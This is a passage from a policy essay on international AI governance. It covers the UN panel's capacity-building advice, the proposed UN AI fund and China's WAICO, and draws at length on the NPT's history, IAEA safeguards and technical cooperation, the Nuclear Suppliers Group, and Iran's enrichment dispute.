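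India's interests also differ because it hopes to be a supplier. At the Security Council in September 2025, its representative asked for AI's benefits to be accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). A year later, Jaishankar told the General Assembly that AI would be "very much part of our partnership agenda with the global South". An agency that gave poor countries free models and computing power would help India's partners but compete with what India hopes to offer them.

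### What the UN panel advised

The UN's scientific panel described three routes to AI access in a brief on capacity-building published just before the Bridgetown summit in November 2026. A country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel advises governments to choose based on the problem they want to solve, their resources and their national priorities.

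Its most practical finding, on cost, is that countries can successfully adapt modest language models using open models, rented computing power and well-chosen local data. The panel considers data, and the rules for managing it, the most reusable investment and the least funded. A good collection of recorded Hausa speech, for example, could improve both this year's model and its successor, whereas the chips that process it will soon be out of date.

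The brief also warns that access alone does not ensure a benefit. Systems built for specific tasks in health and agriculture have delivered documented benefits, but models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. In some of these languages, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the website of a UN innovation network. A developer that tests its model only in English may therefore miss dangers that affect everyone. The panel suggests that countries create test sets with native speakers, and Boechat also wants governments to run such tests, including in dialects, before they use a model in public services.

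Rich countries have not solved this problem either. Boechat cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, showing that 83% of its members have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. An agency that trained evaluators would be useful to richer members too.

The panel's advice suits a government with little money and meets the demands for usable and adaptable models fairly well. Its promise of "sovereign AI" is more doubtful. A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep that copy for good, but it still depends on a foreign company to publish the next one. If it rents computing power abroad, it also depends on the data centre's owner. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that the UN treats the worldwide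 spread of AI as inevitable and that its emphasis on private investment and capacity-building threatens to reinforce poor countries' reliance on infrastructure in the Global North.

The panel considers the effect of frontier models on economy-wide productivity still uncertain. Countries that take the cheaper routes will have saved a great deal of money if the effect turns out to be small, but will fall further behind if it is large.

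The panel also says countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by following its advice, while frontier developers keep effective guardrails on their own models. This is true of risks that come from a government's own choices, such as putting an untested chatbot in a clinic. But careful choices at home don't protect a country from a cyberattack carried out with someone else's frontier model.

### The proposed UN fund

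Much of this advice assumes someone will pay for it. The UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, and the Global Digital Compact asked Secretary-General António Guterres that year for voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. A later UN report on the subject lists computing power, data sets and AI models among the foundations countries need. In February 2026 Guterres set out plans for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion for basic capacity in developing countries, according to the Daily Tribune (2026).

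The fund was still a proposal in mid-September, when Schoemaker listed it among the matters the next Secretary-General will inherit, and it did not yet exist when Suminwa supported it a few days later. A capacity-building network was further along, with centres nominated in more than twenty countries.

Three billion dollars is about what the computing cluster for a single leading training run cost in 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimate. Divided equally among the 134 states of the developing countries' bloc, it would come to about $22 million each. That could pay for training courses, language data and some shared computing, all of which the panel recommends, but it would not bring any of these countries near the frontier. If the money has to come from donations, the fund will also depend on the goodwill of rich governments and technology companies. That would make it a weak inducement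 in a treaty negotiation, since a state asked to accept permanent limits would want to know that the payments will continue.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved faster than the UN. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Pakistan signed, and Dar praised the organisation in the speech where he warned against gatekeeping.

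Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37 within about two weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records the ceremonies for Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Governments normally have to ratify such an agreement after signing it, so a signature is not yet a full commitment.

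The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's summary does not mention inspections, penalties or limits on what members may build, and it does not explain how members will vote or who will pay. Schoemaker describes WAICO as a cooperation body rather than a rule-making one.

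WAICO is therefore a kind of AI agency, but it lacks the powers that the Finnish and Norwegian appeal called for. Its quick growth is good evidence that many governments will join an organisation that offers access and asks little in return, but it doesn't show that they would let inspectors into their data centres, because WAICO hasn't asked them to.

Xi said WAICO responded to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and Chinese officials present AI as a public good that every country should share. Guterres attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, and said every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence gave the organisation some international standing, though it is not part of the UN.

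Before WAICO, China's capacity-building plan of September 2024, called "for Good and for All", had promised developing countries ten training courses and seminars by the end of 2025. Dar used nearly the same phrase when he praised WAICO two years later. Chen describes the package presented in Shanghai in July 2026 as training, infrastructure and a bid for greater influence over global rules. This offer is more modest than the organisation's name suggests. China has few advanced chips to give away because its own supply is restricted. Its most useful contribution to poorer countries may be the open-weight models that its companies publish, which a country can download without joining any organisation.

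Critics see WAICO as a way for China to win customers and diplomatic support. Chen writes that Beijing is "courting" the Global South. In Paris in February 2025, before China proposed the organisation, Vice President Vance warned governments that technology partnerships with authoritarian states would leave them under those states' control. The US government has a commercial interest in this warning, since it wants many of the same countries to buy American chips.

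Schoemaker's criticism is harder to dismiss because he also applies it to American arrangements, including Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supplies of materials for AI hardware. Such groups choose their own members, and a state with nothing to trade must accept the terms it is offered. He calls the result "dependency with better access". Countries that train their officials on Chinese systems and build their services on Chinese models will find it expensive to leave. But they would face a similar problem with an American supplier, and a government that can turn to either is more likely to get acceptable terms than one with a single offer.

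## How the NPT gave two classes of states different duties

A country that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers of AI may get a better price, but neither supplier has any obligation to it. Most countries were in a similar position in the 1960s with the states that had nuclear technology. They used the NPT negotiations to get written promises from those states, but accepted heavier duties than those states did.

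### What the treaty requires

Article IX(3) of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964, but India could not because it first tested in 1974. Nothing a state does later changes its class, so a nuclear-weapon state that scrapped its whole arsenal would still count as one.

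The duties and rights of each class, from the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are as follows:

| | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | Keep them, but may not transfer them or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them | May not make them, acquire them or seek help in making them |
| Inspection (III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
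| Exports (III) | May supply non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | Same |
| Peaceful technology (IV) | Right to use it; must help others if able | Same, and help should go especially to them |
| Disarmament (VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | Same |
| Amendments (VIII) | Each has a veto | Only those on the IAEA's Board have a veto |
| Withdrawal (X) | Three months' notice, with reasons | Same |

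Article I has gaps that favour the nuclear-weapon states. They may help one another with weapons, as India complained during the negotiations. They may also station weapons in an allied country if they keep control of them. The United States had 7,000 warheads in West Germany at the time, and Soviet negotiators understood that the treaty would not prohibit such arrangements.

Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a state that builds a bomb loses its claim to the technology. No clause releases a state from Article II if it receives no technology or if the nuclear powers do not disarm. The treaty also does not specify how much help members must give.

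Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states this service at a low price, but they never received it. The treaty barred them from making the explosives themselves because the same devices could be used as weapons.

Article VI is a single sentence that requires negotiations on nuclear disarmament, on ending the arms race "at an early date", and on a treaty on general disarmament. It does not specify which weapons must be destroyed or by what year.

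Under Article X, a member can leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member judges this for itself, but must explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified documents, describes how a US official noticed in 1968 that a state could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy" while a member, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb.

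Article X also required the parties to hold a conference after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, without the option of ending it immediately.

### How states negotiated the inequality

Ireland, a neutral country without nuclear weapons, proposed the basic division of duties in a resolution that the UN General Assembly unanimously approved in 1961. States with nuclear weapons would not hand them over, and other states would not make or acquire them. In return, these other states would get only the same commitment from one another.

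Most of the later talks took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen nations that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The two argued for years because Moscow wanted to rule out a planned NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified official history, follows the bargaining almost week by week.

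In November 1965, the committee's eight non-aligned members set out their own terms by sponsoring General Assembly resolution 2028, which called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Both superpowers voted for it, which committed them to little because the resolution did not define an acceptable balance.

In August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty, which showed how little they thought they had to concede. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and set no end date for the treaty. The safeguards article was blank because the two governments had not agreed on its text. In his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Johnson (1967) said the issue was no longer who had nuclear weapons but whether nations would stop a bad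 situation from getting worse.

Other governments disagreed. India wanted every party, including the nuclear powers, to stop making nuclear weapons. Sweden wanted the treaty to come with a ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of material for bombs. Romania, a Soviet ally, wanted the nuclear powers to take specific steps towards disarmament, and members to decide what to do if they had not done so within five years.

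Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, asked for less. His draft would have required the nuclear-weapon states only to negotiate, but on a list of goals that included a test ban and the destruction of stockpiles. American and Soviet negotiators removed the list. Washington then replaced "each nuclear-weapon State" with "each of the Parties", so Mexico had the same duty to negotiate disarmament as the United States. Sweden later persuaded the superpowers to add the words "at an early date".

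No one obtained a schedule for disarmament. According to *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015), Castañeda called his own article an "imperfect obligation". He thought that insisting on specific disarmament steps in the immediate future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of the treaty. Sweden also came to accept this view, but India did not.

American allies pressed hardest on how long the treaty should last. Italy's ambassador called a permanent treaty an "iron corset", and his government proposed 15 years. Japan wanted members to be able to reconsider after about five. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, replied to a similar Italian idea that it would produce "eight-month pregnancies", by which he meant that states would come close to building a bomb and then wait for the deadline. The United States eventually suggested letting each member leave freely after 25 years.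 The final text kept the 25 years but let a majority of members decide what would happen then, instead of letting each member leave freely.

The nuclear powers also kept security guarantees out of the treaty. Nigeria wanted them to defend any member threatened with nuclear weapons. Egypt wanted them to promise never to use such weapons against members that had none on their territory, an idea the Soviet premier had proposed. The American military objected that this promise would discriminate against allies with US weapons on their soil. Instead, the superpowers and Britain offered a separate Security Council resolution and declarations that they would seek immediate help for a victim, though any of the three could veto that help.

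Negotiators treated the sharing of nuclear technology much as they treated disarmament. Mexico proposed a "duty to contribute" to other members' peaceful programmes. The American delegation feared an open-ended commitment and softened this to a duty to "co-operate in contributing". Italy's foreign minister suggested that the nuclear powers sell nuclear material to other states below the market price, with part of the payments going to a UN development fund. The Americans privately called this an expensive "bribe". The General Assembly won a little more in the spring of 1968, including a reference to "the needs of the developing areas of the world".

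West Germany did better than most states in the negotiations. It wanted to protect its nuclear industry, avoid foreign inspectors as far as possible, and keep open the possibility that a future united Europe could inherit French or British weapons. The United States assured it that the treaty would allow such an inheritance, and European states won the right to negotiate inspection jointly. President Johnson joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty", according to the National Security Archive. West Germany still did not sign until 1969.

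West Germany had influence because the Soviet Union saw it as the state the treaty most needed to bind and considered its membership essential. Poor countries without nuclear industries could not make a comparable threat to stay out. If the same holds for AI, India will have far more influence over a treaty than the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The General Assembly endorsed the NPT on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) records. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. India, Brazil, Argentina and France were among the abstainers, according to the IAEA.

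### Who has to accept inspectors

Safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states are comprehensive. The IAEA can check all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in these states' peaceful activities, whether imported or produced at home. The checks exist only to keep this material out of nuclear explosives, which the five nuclear-weapon states may lawfully make, so those five states' negotiators saw no reason for inspections in their own countries.

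West Germany and Italy had a commercial concern about inspections. Their power companies would have to open plants to inspectors, while American and British competitors would not. The US ambassador in Bonn expected the Germans to object that inspectors from Eastern Europe might steal industrial secrets. France was an even closer rival. It belonged to Euratom, the European body that already inspected nuclear material in its member states, but it was a nuclear-weapon state and refused to sign the NPT.

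The obvious remedy was to inspect every state, and Burma, India and Sweden all asked for some version of this, but the Soviet Union would not allow inspectors on its territory. According to U.S. Department of State records, Canada suggested a way around the refusal in September 1967. It would reconsider its own objection to unequal safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear activities.

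On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance" once safeguards applied under the treaty. *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (Press, 1967), a New Zealand newspaper report, cited sources who said this would exempt only six reactors, all at military sites. Two days after Johnson's offer, the British government made a similar one and told Parliament that it was doing so "to assist these negotiations" (Hansard, 1967).

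Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, welcomed Johnson's offer as a significant step towards equality. But at a NATO meeting on 6 December his government still wanted assurances that safeguards would be reciprocal, and Italy would not support any of the three drafts under discussion. The offers made unequal inspection easier to defend at home but did not settle the dispute. The wording that let Euratom's members deal with the IAEA as a group mattered more in the end.

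All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made voluntary agreements with the IAEA, which took effect between 1978 and 1989. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) finds that the American and British agreements offer roughly the access Johnson pledged, at least in theory, while the other three are narrower. The IAEA has inspected only a small share of the plants these states have offered. It has little reason to spend more of its budget on them, because it would learn nothing about American warheads by accounting for all the uranium in an American power station.

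### Seats on the IAEA's Board

The IAEA's Board also gives some states a better position than others, but based on their nuclear technology rather than weapons. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including in the production of materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced member from each of the statute's eight regions not represented among the ten, which brings the number of designated seats to 13.

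Regional quotas govern the elected seats, and half of those seats come up for election each year. An elected state serves two years and cannot serve a consecutive term in the same category. Designated states can return every year, so in practice most of them hold their seats permanently.

Japan, Germany and Canada usually hold designated seats even though they have no nuclear weapons, and India usually holds one even though it hasn't joined the NPT. A state can also lose its designated seat. In 1977 the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt as the designated African member because other governments objected to apartheid, even though South Africa's nuclear industry was more advanced. Every Board member has one vote and none has a veto, so technically advanced states have a lasting presence on the Board but can be outvoted.

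An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all its members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member that sits on this Board when the proposal circulates. A state elected to the Board can therefore block an amendment during its two-year term. American negotiators tried to remove the Board members' veto in December 1967, but their Soviet counterparts wanted a stable treaty. No state has ever succeeded in amending the NPT, and the 1967 cut-off date is as hard to change as the rest of the treaty.

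### Was the treaty a bargain?

Diplomats often describe the NPT as a "grand bargain" between its two classes. Thomas Graham, a former American arms-control ambassador quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says non-nuclear-weapon states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for peaceful technology and a pledge from the nuclear powers. On this view, they have reason to feel cheated, and perhaps less bound by the treaty, if the nuclear powers do not keep their side of the bargain.

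Others see the treaty mainly as mutual restraint among states that feared their neighbours' weapons. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a teaching text, traces the idea to the late 1950s, when its first backers worried that the spread of weapons could set off wars between smaller states or draw in the superpowers. Harries argues that the states which objected to the treaty's injustice but supported it anyway did so because their security mattered more to them. A state that joined for this reason still gains from its neighbours' restraint even when the nuclear powers break their promises.

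The two views lead to different readings of the treaty. An essay hosted by the Federation of American Scientists notes that the ban on spreading weapons is in tension with the rights to share technology and to withdraw. Some critics want the ban to override those rights wherever they conflict. A government that thinks it agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for those rights will not agree.

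American records contain good evidence that governments wanted mutual restraint. In February 1967, the United States told Italy that states should join because of their own interests, without seeking "compensation" through disarmament by the nuclear powers. A government hoping to concede little would naturally say this, so the remark is weaker evidence than it seems. Other governments' requests are better evidence. Italy wanted its neighbours and all the states close to building a bomb to join. Nigeria wanted a right to withdraw if another state's refusal to join upset the balance of power in its region. When a State Department official suggested dropping compulsory safeguards, the US arms-control agency replied that without them Egypt would continue to suspect Israel.

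Hard bargaining also shaped the treaty. Between the drafts of August 1967 and the final text, negotiators added or strengthened nearly everything it gives non-nuclear-weapon states, apart from one another's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The superpowers accepted these changes because they needed other states to sign. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Geneva committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last".

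The promises were weak because the states receiving them could not enforce them. Harries found in British archives that officials prepared to tell the West Germans that regular review conferences would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's negotiator, asked what would happen if a conference judged progress unsatisfactory. Sweden wanted the treaty to list lack of disarmament as a reason for withdrawing, but the superpowers refused.

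Historians have also described the result as a hierarchy that included a bargain. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations, argues that states without the bomb managed to write their preferences into the treaty. *The Nuclear Club* is harsher, arguing that the nuclear order perpetuated hierarchy and displaced violence from rich countries to poor ones.

On balance, the record suggests that most states joined mainly for mutual restraint, and that bargaining made the inequality tolerable. India's refusal to join fits this explanation. The neighbour India feared most was China, which had no intention of signing and could have kept its bombs even if it had. India would have given up the option of building its own bombs without gaining any restraint from China, and the treaty's promises of technology and disarmament were too weak to make up for that.

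Under an AI treaty, many developing states would be in a position closer to India's. Kenya has little reason to fear that Tanzania will train a frontier model. The models that could harm Kenya come mainly from the United States and China, the two countries most likely to demand the right to keep building them. Unless a treaty also restrained those two, most developing states would gain little security from one another's promises, so an agency would have to attract them with benefits that the NPT promised only vaguely.

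## What the NPT promised in peaceful technology and what it delivered

The NPT's vaguest benefits come from Article IV, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It does not guarantee that anyone will sell a member a reactor, though a government that joined in 1970 hoping to buy one might have read it that way.

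The right to peaceful nuclear technology protects a state from interference. Joining the NPT does not stop a country from building a nuclear power station, but no particular country has to help it do so.

Suppliers have some obligation under this duty, but nearly every important decision is left to them. The duty doesn't specify any technology or price, and the treaty creates no body to judge whether an exchange was as full as possible. A government that refuses a sale because it distrusts the buyer can also plausibly say that the treaty requires caution, since it bans helping others make a bomb and exporting without safeguards.

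Iran found out how little Article IV guarantees when it tried to finish its first power reactor. A West German company began building it at Bushehr in 1975 and stopped after the 1979 revolution. Iran was a member of the NPT throughout, but Russia didn't agree to complete the work until 1995, and the reactor first supplied electricity in 2011.

### How the IAEA's technical cooperation works

Developing states get more regular help from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Any IAEA member can apply, according to the IAEA's *How to participate*. That includes India, which is outside the NPT, so the programme is not a reward for giving up nuclear weapons.

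The programme runs in two-year cycles. A government first sends the IAEA a note with its priorities and proposed projects. For the 2028–29 cycle, the IAEA asked for these notes by 31 May 2026, 19 months before work would begin, and advised governments to use their previous allocation as a guide to what they could afford.

IAEA staff then check whether each project is feasible and safe, and the safeguards department checks whether it could help a weapons programme, as the IAEA's *The TC programme cycle* explains. A committee of member states reviews the whole programme before the Board of Governors votes on it. Work on a national project starts once the recipient has paid a share of the cost, though least developed countries pay nothing.

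Recipients get training, visiting experts and equipment. A young technician might spend up to a year at a foreign laboratory on a fellowship, while a senior scientist might visit one for up to two weeks. Much of the work has little to do with electricity. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) assigns €35.2 million of the €129.1 million the IAEA expected to have for the programme in 2026 to human health, including cancer treatment, €17.6 million to food and agriculture, and €6.9 million to nuclear power. One agricultural method is to sterilise insect pests with radiation and release them, so that they mate without producing young.

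The IAEA told its Board that its technical cooperation programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them least developed countries. The programme had €135 million available that year, an average of about €900,000 for each. That is enough to train specialists and buy some medical equipment, but not to build a power reactor, which costs billions.

### Why voluntary funding matters

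The IAEA pays for most of its inspections from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute an assessed share. Most of the money for technical cooperation comes from a separate fund. Governments agree on an annual target for this fund and suggest each member's share, but contributions are voluntary.

The draft 2027 target for helping countries use nuclear technology is €98 million, according to the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The IAEA plans to spend €171.4 million from its regular budget that year on nuclear verification, almost all of it for safeguards, which check that countries do not misuse the technology. The target is 57% of that amount.

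This comparison overstates the gap in spending. With other donations and another €31.1 million from the regular budget to manage it, technical cooperation would have about €159 million in 2027. Safeguards also rely on donations for some of their work. The more important difference between the two is how reliable their funding is.

IAEA members that fall more than two years behind on their assessed dues lose their vote, but there is no such penalty for failing to pay into the technical cooperation fund. In 2024, 111 of 177 members paid their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Spain, Chile and New Zealand were among the 50. The Democratic Republic of the Congo paid €50,000, five times its share.

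The fund still collected 95% of its target in 2024 and 99.6% in 2025, because the largest contributors usually pay. Some governments treat their share as an obligation. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026*, for example, records a payment of $3.93 million as a "voluntary assessed contribution".

Recipients have a stronger complaint about the size of the target. The draft target for 2027 is the same as the one members set for 2025, although prices have risen and twenty countries joined the IAEA in the preceding decade. The Board also approves "footnote-a" projects, which the fund cannot pay for and which must wait for a donor. The *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) gives their total as about €59 million in 2025, nearly 60% of the fund's size. Donors can choose which ones to fund, so a project's chances depend partly on whether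 a richer government likes it.

Compulsory contributions would not fully solve this problem. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, written for The Korea Times by nuclear safeguards and diplomacy specialists John Carlson and John Tilemann, reports that the United States and China, which account for 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, have increasingly paid their assessed dues late. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. Its inspections and technical help both depend on money from these two governments, and an AI agency would also need their funding most.

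Developing states also object to conditions on help. In a statement to the Board, the G-77 and China (2026) rejected any suggestion that a country must meet nuclear security requirements before it gets help. They also complained about suppliers who delay or deny equipment and countries that refuse visas to trainees. Members could not settle these arguments at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026. According to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), the conference passed none of the five resolutions it usually adopts to guide the agency's staff, one of which covers technical cooperation.

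### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The complaint about denied equipment goes back to India's first nuclear test, in May 1974. India made the plutonium for it in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. But exporters saw that a buyer could use civilian nuclear aid to build a bomb.

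Seven exporting countries began meeting in London the next year: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published guidelines on what to sell and on what terms. Each government applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws. The guidelines called for special restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, because those plants can make the material for a bomb.

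The group tightened its terms in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme using imported industrial equipment. It began to control goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as certain machine tools. It also agreed that non-nuclear-weapon states should get nuclear exports only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 2011 it set criteria for selling enrichment technology, including that buyers belong to the NPT and accept more intrusive inspections.

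Many developing states see the exporters' group as a closed club rewriting the NPT's terms. They accepted inspections and expected access to technology in return. The exporters then met in private and added conditions that most treaty members never voted on. A state can join the group only if every existing member consents. In *The NPT at a Crossroads* (Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and colleagues, 2026), Sanaa Alvira finds that disputes over export controls and conditions have consistently shaped the positions of many non-nuclear-weapon states at the treaty's review conferences.

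Suppliers reply that the treaty already prohibited exports without safeguards but did not list the equipment it covered, so someone had to. They also compete for sales. If one exporter insists on strict terms, buyers will go to another that does not, and both will come under pressure to relax their terms. Suppliers argue that common rules make trade easier because governments can approve sales with more confidence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown to 48 members, including Brazil, South Africa and China.

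This reply works well for the list of equipment, which Article III needs in order to function, but less well for enrichment plants. The NPT allows members to sell these under safeguards, but the suppliers decided that safeguards were not enough. They had good reason to worry, but a buyer who had accepted every inspection the treaty required could fairly say that the terms had changed.

### The exemption for India

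In September 2008 the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the requirement for safeguards on all nuclear material. India could not have met that requirement without giving up its weapons. The exemption allowed India to buy reactors and uranium from abroad while keeping its bombs and staying outside the NPT.

The United States had pressed for the exemption. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment technology. American officials argued that the deal brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than the old policy of refusing nuclear trade had. They also wanted closer ties with India as China grew stronger.

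Several smaller members of the group, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted before giving way. Critics pointed out that India had little uranium of its own, so imported fuel for its power stations would free domestic uranium for weapons. They also said the exemption contradicted a 1995 decision by NPT members that new nuclear exports should require comprehensive safeguards.

India's exemption mainly damaged the treaty's promise that joining would bring a benefit. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1991, so it had to accept inspection of all its nuclear material in order to trade. India kept its weapons and still gained access to the market. The exemption was limited to an outsider whose friendship the main supplier wanted, and Pakistan did not get the similar treatment it sought. A large state deciding whether to join an AI treaty could conclude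 that it might get better terms by staying out and waiting.

### Uranium enrichment and Iran

Governments disagree most about how Article IV's right applies to enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share, usually in centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. The same machines can enrich uranium to either level, and by the time it reaches 5% they have done more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%.

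Iran says that Article IV gives it the right to enrich uranium. The American government has usually denied that the treaty contains this right. Article IV doesn't mention enrichment, though it refers to the "production" of nuclear energy. Iran's position has better support from 1968, when William Foster, the head of the US arms-control agency, told the Senate that enrichment for peaceful purposes under safeguards would not break the treaty. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states.

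A member in good standing can therefore enrich uranium without breaking the NPT, but nobody has to sell it centrifuges. Iran's claim to a right to enrich is weaker because it hid its programme and broke its safeguards agreement, and because the UN Security Council ordered it to stop enriching in 2006. The Council's decisions bind states even when a treaty would otherwise allow what they forbid.

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, with limits on its centrifuges and stockpile, without settling the legal disagreement. After the United States abandoned the deal, Iran built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a level no power reactor in Iran needed. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that month.

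Diplomacy has not settled the matter since. Iran and the United States clashed over it at the NPT's failed review conference in May 2026 (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Iranian state media reported that Tehran blamed the standoff on American and Israeli attacks and warned that the resolution could help bring about the "ultimate collapse" of the non-proliferation system (PressTV, *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime*, 2026).

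Iran's Bushehr power station has caused much less trouble. Carlson and Tilemann note that the bombing forced inspectors to leave the country, but that the IAEA still inspects Bushehr. Russia supplies the fuel and has agreed to take it back after use, so Iran doesn't need to enrich uranium for the reactor.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has tried to offer other countries a similar assurance without making them depend on one supplier. It owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large power reactor, and stores it at a metals plant in Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan. The Board approved the reserve in 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019. Donors contributed the roughly $150 million it cost, including $50 million from the American investor Warren Buffett through a private foundation.

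A country can buy uranium from the bank if it has lost its supply and cannot replace it on the market or through another government. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of its nuclear material. The country pays the market price. The bank provides uranium but not the centrifuges used to enrich it, and an AI agency could similarly be designed to share a product without sharing the means of making it.

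Some developing states worried that suppliers would use the fuel bank as an excuse to restrict enrichment. When the IAEA's Board voted, 28 members supported the bank, none opposed it and six abstained, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. To address this concern, the IAEA did not require buyers to give up enrichment. That made the bank easier to accept but weakened it as a tool against proliferation, since a country can buy from it and still build its own enrichment plant.

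The bank cannot remove every reason to distrust foreign supply. A buyer still needs a company to turn the uranium into fuel rods that fit its reactor, and the bank holds only enough for one large reactor, which would not go far if several countries lost their suppliers at once. Iran has its own reasons for scepticism. In the 1970s it took a stake in Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company, and lent money for its plant. After the revolution Iran first pulled back from the arrangement, then asked for its share of the uranium, and France refused.

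No country is known to have drawn on the bank. The commercial market may simply work well, in which case fear of losing fuel was never the main reason states wanted to enrich uranium. A reserve can reassure a government that only wants electricity, but it is of little use to one that wants the option of making a bomb.

### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

Suppliers are cautious because they believe civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He then checked, year by year, whether countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, accounting for factors such as security threats and economic development.

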